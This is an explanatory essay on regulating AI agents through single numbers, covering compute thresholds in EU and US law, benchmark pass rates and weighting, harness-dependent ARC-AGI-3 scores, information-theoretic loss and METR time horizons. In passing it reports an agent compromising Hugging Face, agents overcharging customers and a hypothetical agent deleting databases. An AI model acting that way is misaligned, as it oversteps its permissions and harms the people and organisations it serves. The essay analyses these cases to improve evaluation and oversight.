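# Governing AI agents by a single number, and the alternatives

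## AI agents and the numbers used to govern them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so that it can plan and take many actions towards a goal with little human input. Companies now use agents to write software, conduct business and automate personal errands. Governments, developers and customers want to know how capable an agent is and how much harm it could do, and they often rely on a single number. This number, called a scalar metric, may be the amount of computation used to train the model, the share of test tasks the agent gets right, or the length of task it can finish. A threshold is a value of the metric at which a rule, duty or decision takes effect. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that attach duties to a threshold of training computation, and the largest AI developers attach safeguards to thresholds of their own.

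### An agent at work

An airline might use an agent to handle refunds. If a passenger asks for her money back because the airline cancelled her flight, a language model by itself could only draft a reply. To settle the claim, the agent has to look up the booking, check what happened to the flight, read the fare rules, calculate the refund, send the payment and write to the passenger. The software around the model, called the scaffold, makes this possible. It gives the model the passenger's message, the airline's instructions and a list of tools it may call (the booking database, the payment system, email). When the model writes a call to a tool, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model picks its next step. The scaffold can also enforce limits, such as blocking any payment above 300 euros or ending the loop after forty steps.

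Everything from the passenger's message to the closed claim is one run. The transcript records that run step by step: the instructions, the model's reasoning, each tool call and its result, and the final answer. If a second passenger sends exactly the same complaint, that starts a second run with its own transcript. The second run may go differently, because agents often respond differently to the same input.

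There is no consensus on what counts as an agent, according to *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a report by Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) on a workshop of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution in October 2025. Some people count any system that uses tools, others require that it can perceive, plan and act, and others require that it keep learning. Tabassi and colleagues recommend treating agency as a matter of degree. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) define agents as systems that independently take actions in pursuit of complex goals with only limited human oversight. The refund agent fits that definition if nobody checks its payments, but arguably doesn't if a clerk approves each one.

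### What there is to decide

Governing such an agent involves several decisions, made by different people. The provider, which develops the model, decides whether to release it. The airline, as deployer, decides whether to offer an agent to its passengers. Someone then has to set the agent's permissions, such as whether it may only propose a refund or also pay it, and up to what amount.

Supervision means deciding which steps wait for a clerk's approval and who reads the records afterwards. It gets harder as agents get faster, and Tabassi and colleagues worry that an agent can act before anyone can review the action or intervene. The airline also needs a rule for when to suspend the agent and who has the authority to do so. If the agent pays the wrong person or wrongly turns a passenger away, a person or an organisation must bear the loss, because an AI system has no legal personality. How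 to divide that liability among developers, deployers, platforms and users is still an open question.

### Three jobs for a number

A number can enter these decisions in three ways.

A number can trigger closer scrutiny. The airline might have a clerk read every claim above 300 euros. That threshold determines only that a person will read the claim, not how the claim will be decided.

A single number can decide a case by itself. If an airline's contract says that its AI agent goes live once it handles 95% of test claims correctly, the agent will be deployed at that score regardless of what else happened in the test runs.

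A number can also track a trend. A chart of an agent's monthly error rate shows managers whether the agent is getting better or worse, but no single month's rate commits anyone to any action.

These uses tolerate very different amounts of error. A number that triggers closer scrutiny can be crude if the scrutiny is good and cases below the threshold can reach it some other way. A number that tracks a trend has to be measured the same way each time, but a constant bias does little harm. A number that decides a case by itself has to be right about that case, because no later step will correct a mistake.

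### The numbers now in use

The law relies mostly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For the usual design of language model, the standard approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would require about 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁵, operations. That would put it over the main European threshold and well under the American ones.

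The EU AI Act uses compute at two levels. The European Commission treats 10²³ operations as one sign that a model is "general-purpose", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The higher threshold has greater consequences. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated Act as at 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is classed as "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission says this threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, and estimates that training at that scale costs tens of millions.

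Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European figure is therefore close to a pure trigger, because it shifts the burden of proof and evidence can overturn it in either direction. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

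California's SB 53 bases developers' duties on two numbers, training compute and annual revenue. The statute (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts put only a few models above the compute threshold.

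The definition provides no way to rebut a model's classification or to designate a model that falls below the threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore not a frontier model, however capable it may be. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations decides outright who is covered, but those covered mostly have to disclose information. The Act does not use this threshold to determine whether a model is safe to release.

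New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act originally had a separate test of $100 million in training costs, but the final version matches California's law on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for both New York and Illinois. In Illinois, however, annual disclosure statements and a ban on false statements start on that date and the main duties start a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

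| Law | Compute threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ operations | Presumption of systemic risk; notice within two weeks; duties to assess and mitigate risk | In force; Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
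| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits for large developers | Signed 6 July 2026; main duties from 1 January 2028 |

Benchmark pass rates are more familiar than compute to people who buy or build agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the results, and the pass rate is the share of tasks that an agent gets right. Article 51 lists benchmarks among the means of judging high-impact capabilities and lets the Commission supplement them, but neither it nor SB 53 sets a score. Composite capability indices merge scores from many benchmarks into a single scale for ranking models or following progress over several years. The time horizon serves much the same purpose, but expresses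 capability as a task length, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Both are mainly used to track trends, although a company could write either into a contract or a release rule.

Developers' own safety policies contain the measures that come closest to deciding whether a model is released. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point to three: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each defines capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. A threshold typically describes an ability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the company's staff judge from tests whether a model has reached it. The result is still a single level on a short scale, and that level determines which controls apply.

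SB 53 has given these levels some legal footing. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, what mitigations follow, and how they review both before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. Companies still choose their own thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this arrangement, arguing that companies hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies get the means to check what the companies report. Toh and Jain are less comfortable with it. They grant that a developer can classify its own model quickly, but point out that no independent party has verified the result.

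### What training compute leaves out

All the legal thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model. That number doesn't change when the airline's engineers build an agent on the model, unless they train it further. They could build three versions of the refund agent on the same model. In the first, the agent drafts each refund and a clerk issues it. The second pays claims of up to 300 euros by itself. The third can pay any amount, change bookings and work through the queue all night unsupervised. All three have the same training compute, but they differ in most of what a sensible manager would worry about.

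Toh and Jain make the same point with a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 0, a system only answers direct prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within a single turn, with human confirmation, and at level 2 it carries out plans of several steps with human checkpoints. At level 3, it operates for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start sub-agents or change its own deployment. The clerk's version of the refund agent is around level 1 or 2, and the overnight version is level 3. In their scheme, a system at level 3 or 4 moves towards the strictest tier of access even when its capability scores alone would put it lower, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of any mistake or misuse.

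The training total also leaves out how long an agent runs and how much computation it uses while working. Tabassi and colleagues point out that developers can often improve an agent's results by letting it use more computation. Longer runs also give errors more time to compound. An agent's security depends on its scaffold, tools, interfaces and environment as well as its model, and agents whose models do well on safety benchmarks often fail when testers attack the whole system.

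A small commercial experiment shows how much an agent's surroundings can affect its performance. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office. As Gardhouse and colleagues retell it, the agent found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to anyone who asked and ended the month at a loss. A later version, with improved models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better there. The same system then ran a machine at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Only the customers had changed, and that difference would not show up in a measure of training compute. This is one anecdote, but agents' results generally depend on the people they deal with as well as on the underlying model.

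In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) calls this the first reported case of its kind. Each model has its own compute figure, but neither figure describes the two models combined or the access they had together.

According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the AI Act itself recognises that autonomy, access to tools, release strategy and the possibility of removing safeguards can all influence systemic risk. The Act also has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which apply according to a system's intended purpose, regardless of compute. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked agents as one system when their joint actions serve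 a high-risk purpose. But the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they cover listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, which do not appear to include an airline's refund desk. Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper mismatch because the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and a fairly stable risk profile afterwards.

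Training compute is also an imperfect measure of a model's capabilities. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its outputs to train a smaller one. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, warns that the smaller model could have frontier capabilities and still fall outside SB 53 unless California also counts the teacher's compute. Training methods are improving too, and Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 53 months (16 × log₂10), which would put it a factor of ten below a fixed American threshold.

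### The case for a single number

With all those gaps it would be easy to conclude that legislators chose badly. That would be too quick.

A company has to know which rules apply before it spends heavily on a training run, and compute is one of the few relevant quantities available at that point. A capability score requires a model to test. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three. If a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips there were and how long they ran can get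 the order of magnitude right without seeing the model.

Training compute is also cheap to measure, because a developer already has the figure from planning the training run. Tabassi and colleagues observe that serious evaluation of agents, especially field testing, is expensive enough to limit who can do it. Compute is also measured in the same unit for every firm, so a regulator can rank them all on one list and defend the order.

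A numerical threshold is also harder to dispute than a verbal definition. A law that applied to "highly autonomous agents" would invite years of dispute over what the words mean, and the experts who met at Brookings could not agree even on the meaning of "agent". It is easy to settle whether 3 × 10²⁶ is larger than 10²⁶. This matters more when the regulator has fewer specialists than the companies it regulates. Article 52 uses this advantage by requiring the provider to prove that its model is an exception.

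Setting a number in advance can also constrain the people who set it. In the week of a planned launch, a company will find it harder to explain away a capability threshold it has already announced than to reach an "overall judgement" that suits it. This is perhaps the best argument for basing a decision on a number alone. The usual alternative, discretion, is slower and less consistent, and leaves more room for lobbying.

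When a single number serves as a first filter, its mistakes also do little harm. If the 10²⁵ threshold covers a harmless model, the provider files a notification and makes its case. If it misses a dangerous one, the Commission can designate that model anyway. Toh and Jain call compute coarse but would still keep it as a floor for classification. Reason Foundation worries about drift but credits the Californian thresholds with a clear and narrow scope, and they do spare small companies a burden meant for large ones. A draft federal bill from Anthropic similarly separates the filter from the decision. According to a Baker Botts summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would use model size together with revenue or research spending to determine which developers the rules cover. To block a model, the government would have to go before a federal judge over a foreseeable,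 near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

Most of these advantages hold even if the number is inaccurate for a particular agent. Inaccuracy hardly matters when the number only triggers a closer look, but it matters a great deal if people skip that look and use the number alone to decide the agent's release, its permissions, how much supervision it gets, when to stop it and who pays for its mistakes. Training compute can't settle all of this, since it is the same for all three refund agents. A score from testing the agent itself is a better candidate. But if the airline's agent gets 95% of its test claims right, whether it should pay out money unattended depends on what went into that score.

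## How an agent's run becomes one number and what is lost

To arrive at a score of 95%, the airline needs test claims with known right answers. Suppose its engineers write 100 claims and have the refund agent attempt each one five times, producing 500 transcripts. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and the engineers average the marks, perhaps weighting some claims more heavily. They may then combine the result with scores from other tests into an index. Each step discards information that later steps can't recover.

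### From transcript to pass or fail

An agent may take thousands of actions and write millions of tokens of reasoning before it submits an answer (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). The grader usually checks only the final answer or the state in which the agent left the files or database. It may compare the answer with a stored solution, run software tests or use another language model to judge the result. Researchers call this outcome-only evaluation because the score depends on the result and not on how the agent reached it.

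The airline's grader might check that the right sum went to the right account. An agent would then pass whether it verified the passenger's identity or skipped that step and happened to be dealing with an honest passenger. A pass can also hide poor work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real code.

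Failures vary even more than passes. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that deletes a Git branch, a separate line of work in a project's version history. A model that refuses the task also fails. Kirgis and colleagues note that in customer-service tests, agents have refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A grader that requires an exact match scores that the same as a one-cent error.

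The difference can be expensive. Take two agents that each fail 100 of 1,000 runs, so that both have a pass rate of 90%. The cautious agent fails in only one way: it stops and leaves the claim to a clerk, at a cost of $10. The destructive agent stops 98 times and twice deletes a database, at $50,000 each time. Their mean losses per run are:

- Cautious agent: (100 × $10) / 1,000 = $1
- Destructive agent: (98 × $10 + 2 × $50,000) / 1,000 = $100.98

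The pass rate can improve while the losses hardly change. If the developer fixes 50 of the destructive agent's 98 harmless stops, the agent's pass rate rises to 95%, but its mean loss falls only to $100.48. A short test may also miss the deletions. If the agent deletes a database twice in 1,000 runs on average, a test of 100 runs has an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of containing no deletions.

### From single runs to an average

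An agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers repeat the runs and average the results. The average doesn't show how the successes are spread.

On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a predictable agent always solves the same 60 and never solves the other 40. An erratic agent has a 0.6 chance of solving any task, independently on each attempt. Both average 60%. If each agent tries a randomly chosen task five times, the predictable agent has a 60% chance of succeeding all five times, because it always succeeds when the task is one of its 60. The erratic agent's chance is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%.

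Researchers call the chance of succeeding on all k attempts pass^k. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and its attempts are independent, pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ over all the tasks. An agent that averages 60% on single attempts can have a pass^5 anywhere from 7.8% to 60%, and you can't tell from the average where in that range it falls. The two imaginary agents are at opposite ends of the range.

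Which agent is better depends on the job. If a clerk can quickly check each result and ask for another attempt, the erratic agent is much better, because it gets at least one of five attempts right 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), against 60% for the predictable one. If the airline pays out immediately, it should prefer the predictable agent. It can also find out which 40 kinds of claim that agent can't handle and send those to a clerk, which wouldn't work for the erratic agent because its failures aren't confined to particular kinds of claim.

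Some benchmarks now report the stricter measure. On AA-AnalystAgent, which tests models on real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its ordinary average could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, because it may have answered each remaining question correctly up to four times. Pass^k still depends on the accuracy of the marks used to calculate it. On one airline benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered pass^5 by nearly 50%.

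### Weights and compensation

An average over tasks always contains weights, even if nobody chose them. Suppose 10 of the airline's 100 test claims come from fraudsters, and the refund agent handles every honest claim correctly but pays half of the fraudulent ones. It scores 95%, which is what the contract in the previous section required. If fraudsters hear about this and start to send 30% of the claims, the same agent will get only 85% right. Its accuracy on each kind of claim hasn't changed, but the engineers guessed wrong about the mix.

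Weights also let a good mark on one item make up for a bad mark on another, which is known as compensation. A weighted index has the form S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each s is a score on one item and each w is its weight. Say the airline gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, speed 0.3 and identity checks 0.2, and compares two agents:

| | Accuracy | Speed | Identity checks | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
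| Careful agent | 90 | 80 | 95 | 88 |
| Hasty agent | 98 | 96 | 51 | 88 |

The hasty agent skips about half of its identity checks and still ties. A plain weighted sum applies the same rate of exchange at every level, so with these weights two extra points of accuracy always offset a five-point drop in identity checks. An airline might accept that trade when identity checks fall from 95 to 90, but would be unlikely to accept it when they are already at 51.

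A designer can stop good work in one area from making up for a serious error in another. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that IBTimes UK also describes, gives a submission zero on its main measure if it contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation. This also loses detail, because an otherwise good memo with one invented case gets the same zero as a useless one.

An agent's score also depends on which tasks are counted. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI reported a lead of 5.5 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. There may be good reasons for excluding them, but readers can't tell from the reported lead that the two averages cover slightly different sets of tasks.

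### From benchmarks to an index

Some of the benchmarks that go into an index are much harder than others. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains how the research group Epoch AI allows for this in its Capabilities Index. The method resembles the way modern IQ tests work. Epoch assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch then works backwards, searching for the values of C, D and α that best fit the whole collection of scores. With α set to 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below, so the gap between them is 3 units.

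That 3 comes largely from the choice of curve. Lewis argues that other curves can fit the data about as well and would give different distances. He concludes that benchmark scores roughly support an order (this model is better than that one) but can't show how much better. The units are also a convention. Epoch's index originally gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a value of 2.7 and now gives it 150, because Epoch changed the scale. A law with a threshold of 3, written for the original scale, would have exempted GPT-5 before the change and covered it afterward, even though the model was the same.

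Lewis's objection is a bigger problem for charts of progress than for thresholds. A threshold only requires the scale to rank agents in the right order, provided someone keeps the scale fixed. A claim that AI is speeding up requires equal steps on the scale to mean equal gains in ability, so the choice of curve matters a lot for that claim.

The index also leaves out where each model is strong or weak. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tie at 62 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis when Fable runs one notch below its maximum setting. Users did not find them interchangeable. One said that Astra had finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with another model. The 30-person team at Every complained that Astra stopped too soon when asked to build complete software. These are impressions,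 and people who write in about a new model are not a random sample, but a buyer would want to know which kind of work produced the score of 62.

### One model, two scores

The transcript depends on the scaffold, budget and settings the agent ran with, so the same model can get a very different number under a different setup.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of simple games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number people need when they first see the game. An agent gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than this human baseline.

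GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness (also called a scaffold), for $4,100, and 70.3% with another, for $24,200. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness lets the model use memory features that its developer built, which keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

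An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the benchmark's own software. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes this partly to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning and cut off the oldest part of the conversation. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning has trouble learning a game over many moves.

The change of setup also changes how the models rank. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard scores for three leading models and adapter scores for two of them. The remaining figure, for Claude Fable 5.2, comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. It is evidently an adapter score, since it is far above the model's standard score.

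| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads on the standard harness, with Argon far behind. With the adapter, Astra leads and Argon is nearly level. If a regulator attached a duty to a score of 80%, the duty would cover only Fable on the standard harness but all three with the adapter.

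Settings within a harness also affect the score. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapter, it never scored below 96.7%. An outside group, Zeng and colleagues, built a scaffold in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests them against what happens in the game. The scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set of games from 13.33% to 95.35%. Part of the gain came from how the group combined runs. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again with more reasoning effort and kept the better result.

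ARC Prize treats the two harnesses' scores as answers to different questions, and neither is the true score. In an earlier dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, while ARC Prize defended a standard setup as the fair way to compare models. Both are right for different purposes, since someone comparing models needs the common interface, while a company buying an agent should care more about the setup closest to the one it will use, which for OpenAI's products is the adapter. A score can mislead when it is reported without its setup. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's best scores on launch day, 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapter, but OpenAI relied on the higher one to declare the arrival of artificial general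 intelligence, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts.

### The information argument

Information theory gives these losses a general form. Let T be the transcripts, S the score that a grader computes from them, and H the property that the overseer cares about, such as whether the agent checks identities before it pays. Mutual information, written I(H;S), measures in bits how much learning S reduces uncertainty about H on average. If S depends on nothing but T, then

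I(H;S) ≤ I(H;T).

This is the data processing inequality, and the proof is short. There are two ways to split the information that T and S together carry about H:

I(H;T,S) = I(H;T) + I(H;S|T) = I(H;S) + I(H;T|S).

Anyone who has the transcripts can compute the score, so the score adds nothing to them and I(H;S|T) is zero. Therefore

I(H;T) − I(H;S) = I(H;T|S) ≥ 0.

The loss is what an overseer who already has the score, S, could still learn about H from the transcripts. It is zero only if S is sufficient for H, meaning that the transcripts add no information about H beyond S.

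Suppose half of the refund agents on the market always check identities and the other half never do. None of the airline's test claims comes from an impostor, so both kinds of agent pass 95% of them. The score therefore provides zero bits of information about whether an agent checks identities, and a million more such claims wouldn't help. A single transcript provides the one bit needed to tell which kind of agent produced it.

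But the same score may be sufficient for a different H. If every test claim is equally hard for the agent and the runs are independent, the number of passes contains all the information in the transcripts about the agent's chance of passing the next claim. Whether a number loses anything that matters therefore depends on what the airline uses it for, such as deciding on permissions or estimating how many claims its clerks will have to redo.

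The inequality gives the direction of the loss but not its size, and the transcripts may contain little information about H in the first place. It also doesn't account for the effort of reading, so a transcript's information counts in full even if nobody has time to read it.

The statistician David Blackwell extended the point to decisions in the early 1950s. He proved that if one source of evidence is a degraded version of another, a decision-maker with the fuller source can do at least as well on average, whatever her goals and prior beliefs. Intuitively, she can always compute the score from the transcripts, ignore the rest and decide as she would have with the score alone. This assumes that using the fuller source takes no extra time, effort or money.

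That condition matters a lot because reading transcripts is expensive. Suppose the airline pays $5 to have someone read each transcript, or $5,000 for 1,000 of them. If the readers find that the airline was about to buy the destructive agent, which loses about $100 more per run than the cautious one, the reading pays for itself within 50 runs. If they find only harmless stops, the airline has spent $5,000 without changing its decision. It has to weigh the odds before paying for the reading. With 10,000 runs planned and a 5% chance that the agent is the destructive one, reading would save about $50,000 on average, assuming that the readers spot the problem and the airline then switches. With 100 runs planned, it would save about $500, which is less than the $5,000 cost.

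Blackwell's theorem also assumes that what the decision-maker studies doesn't react to her. But developers react to what an overseer measures, so the choice of evidence can change the agents.

### The objection from consistent choice

A defender of single numbers can reply that every decision ends in a ranking. The airline can't deploy half of one agent and half of another. It must prefer one or be indifferent, and if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay to swap agents and end up with the one it started with. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices under risk meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of a single number, called utility. On this view, the many dimensions of an agent's conduct have to be combined into one number at some point, so an overseer may as well do it openly.

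*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposed a bolder version of the idea for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It suggested that maximising one such reward in a rich enough environment could give rise to perception, language, social intelligence and general intelligence. A squirrel that seeks only to maximise its food, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. If maximising one number can produce all these abilities, it seems plausible that one number could also be enough to judge them.

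Vamplew and colleagues (2022) answered in *Scalar reward is not enough* that animals and people pursue conflicting goals, and that a single reward fixes the trade-off between them in advance. A system that tracks its goals separately can adjust when circumstances or its users' wishes change, while one that has learned only the combined total may have to learn again. They also think that a powerful AI system built to maximise one reward would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

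Goals are usually combined in a weighted sum, but some balanced agents can't come first under any weights. Suppose three agents score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45) on usefulness and safety. If the weights add up to 1, the third agent always gets 45 and at least one of the others gets 50 or more. Yet many overseers would choose the third agent without hesitation.

That example is weaker evidence against single numbers than it seems, because an agent's lower score is also a single number, and ranking by it instead of by a weighted sum puts the balanced agent first, with 45 against 0 for each of the other two. Vamplew and colleagues make a good case against fixing the trade-offs too early, but they do not disprove the theorem about consistent choice, and the defender of single numbers is right that a decision can end in a single number.

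The mean losses of $1 and $101 are also single numbers, and an airline could reasonably choose between the cautious and the destructive agent on them alone. To calculate them, the airline had to examine the failures, sort them into stops and deletions, and put a price on each, so it ranked the agents after weighing the evidence. The 90% pass rate that both agents share treats all failures alike before anyone has examined them, so an overseer who has only the pass rate is using it in place of the evidence.

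Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not support that kind of metric. Their utility applies to whole outcomes, including the deleted databases, and belongs to a particular decision-maker. Another airline with good backups might restore a database for $500. For that airline the destructive agent costs $1.98 per run, and may be the better deal if it is slightly cheaper to buy. The second airline can redo the sum if it has the counts (98 stops and two deletions). The pass rate would not help it, and the first airline's $101 would mislead it. This is a practical reason to keep the evidence even after someone has made a sensible ranking from it, particularly when a provider, several deployers and a regulator all have to judge the same agent.

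### When one number is enough

A single number is enough when nothing it leaves out could change the decision. This is more common than critics of benchmarks tend to admit.

Sometimes the number is what the overseer wants to know. A company that wants to predict how many invoices an agent will file correctly needs a pass rate and a rough estimate of its statistical error, provided the invoices will be much like those in the test. In other cases, one agent beats its rival on every measure, such as accuracy, speed and identity checks. It will then win under any positive weights, so there is no need to argue about them, but the overseer still has to look at the separate scores once to know this.

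A single number may also be enough when the stakes are low. If the worst an agent can do is put an email in the wrong folder, its failures all do about the same harm and anyone can reverse them, so averaging them loses little useful information. A crude number can also work as a first filter, as training compute does in the European rules.

The airline needs to know little more than the 95% pass rate for the version of the refund agent that only drafts payments, as long as its clerks reliably spot bad drafts. They will reject about five in every hundred, and the airline can work out whether the agent still saves them time. For the version that pays any amount overnight, the airline has to find out what happened in the 5% the agent failed and how it passed the other 95%.

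## The time horizon as a single measure of capability

A pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. An agent that gets 95% of simple refund claims right may be weaker than one that gets 60% of complicated legal disputes right. The time horizon, which expresses capability as a length of task, is meant to put every AI on one scale that outsiders can understand.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR plots each AI's horizon against its release date, and Wall Street investors now study the chart for signs that the AI boom is tapering off, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an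 AI boom?* Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that the chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. The measure reaches lawmakers, although none of the laws described earlier sets a threshold in hours.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can mark. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long.

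An AI then attempts each task six times, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. For each AI, METR fits the curve

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where t is the human time in minutes and p is the AI's chance of success. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. A stronger AI has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. At p = 0.5 the log-odds are zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the log-odds are log 4, or about 1.386, which makes the 80% horizon 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

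Two AIs can share a 50% horizon of 8 hours and still have very different curves:

| | Steep curve (β = 0.7) | Flat curve (β = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% horizon | 2 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Success on a 15-minute task | 97% | 85% |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 20% | 33% |

An airline whose refund claims take a clerk 15 minutes would see five times as many failures from the second AI as from the first, but a research group that wants an occasional success on a very hard problem might prefer the second.

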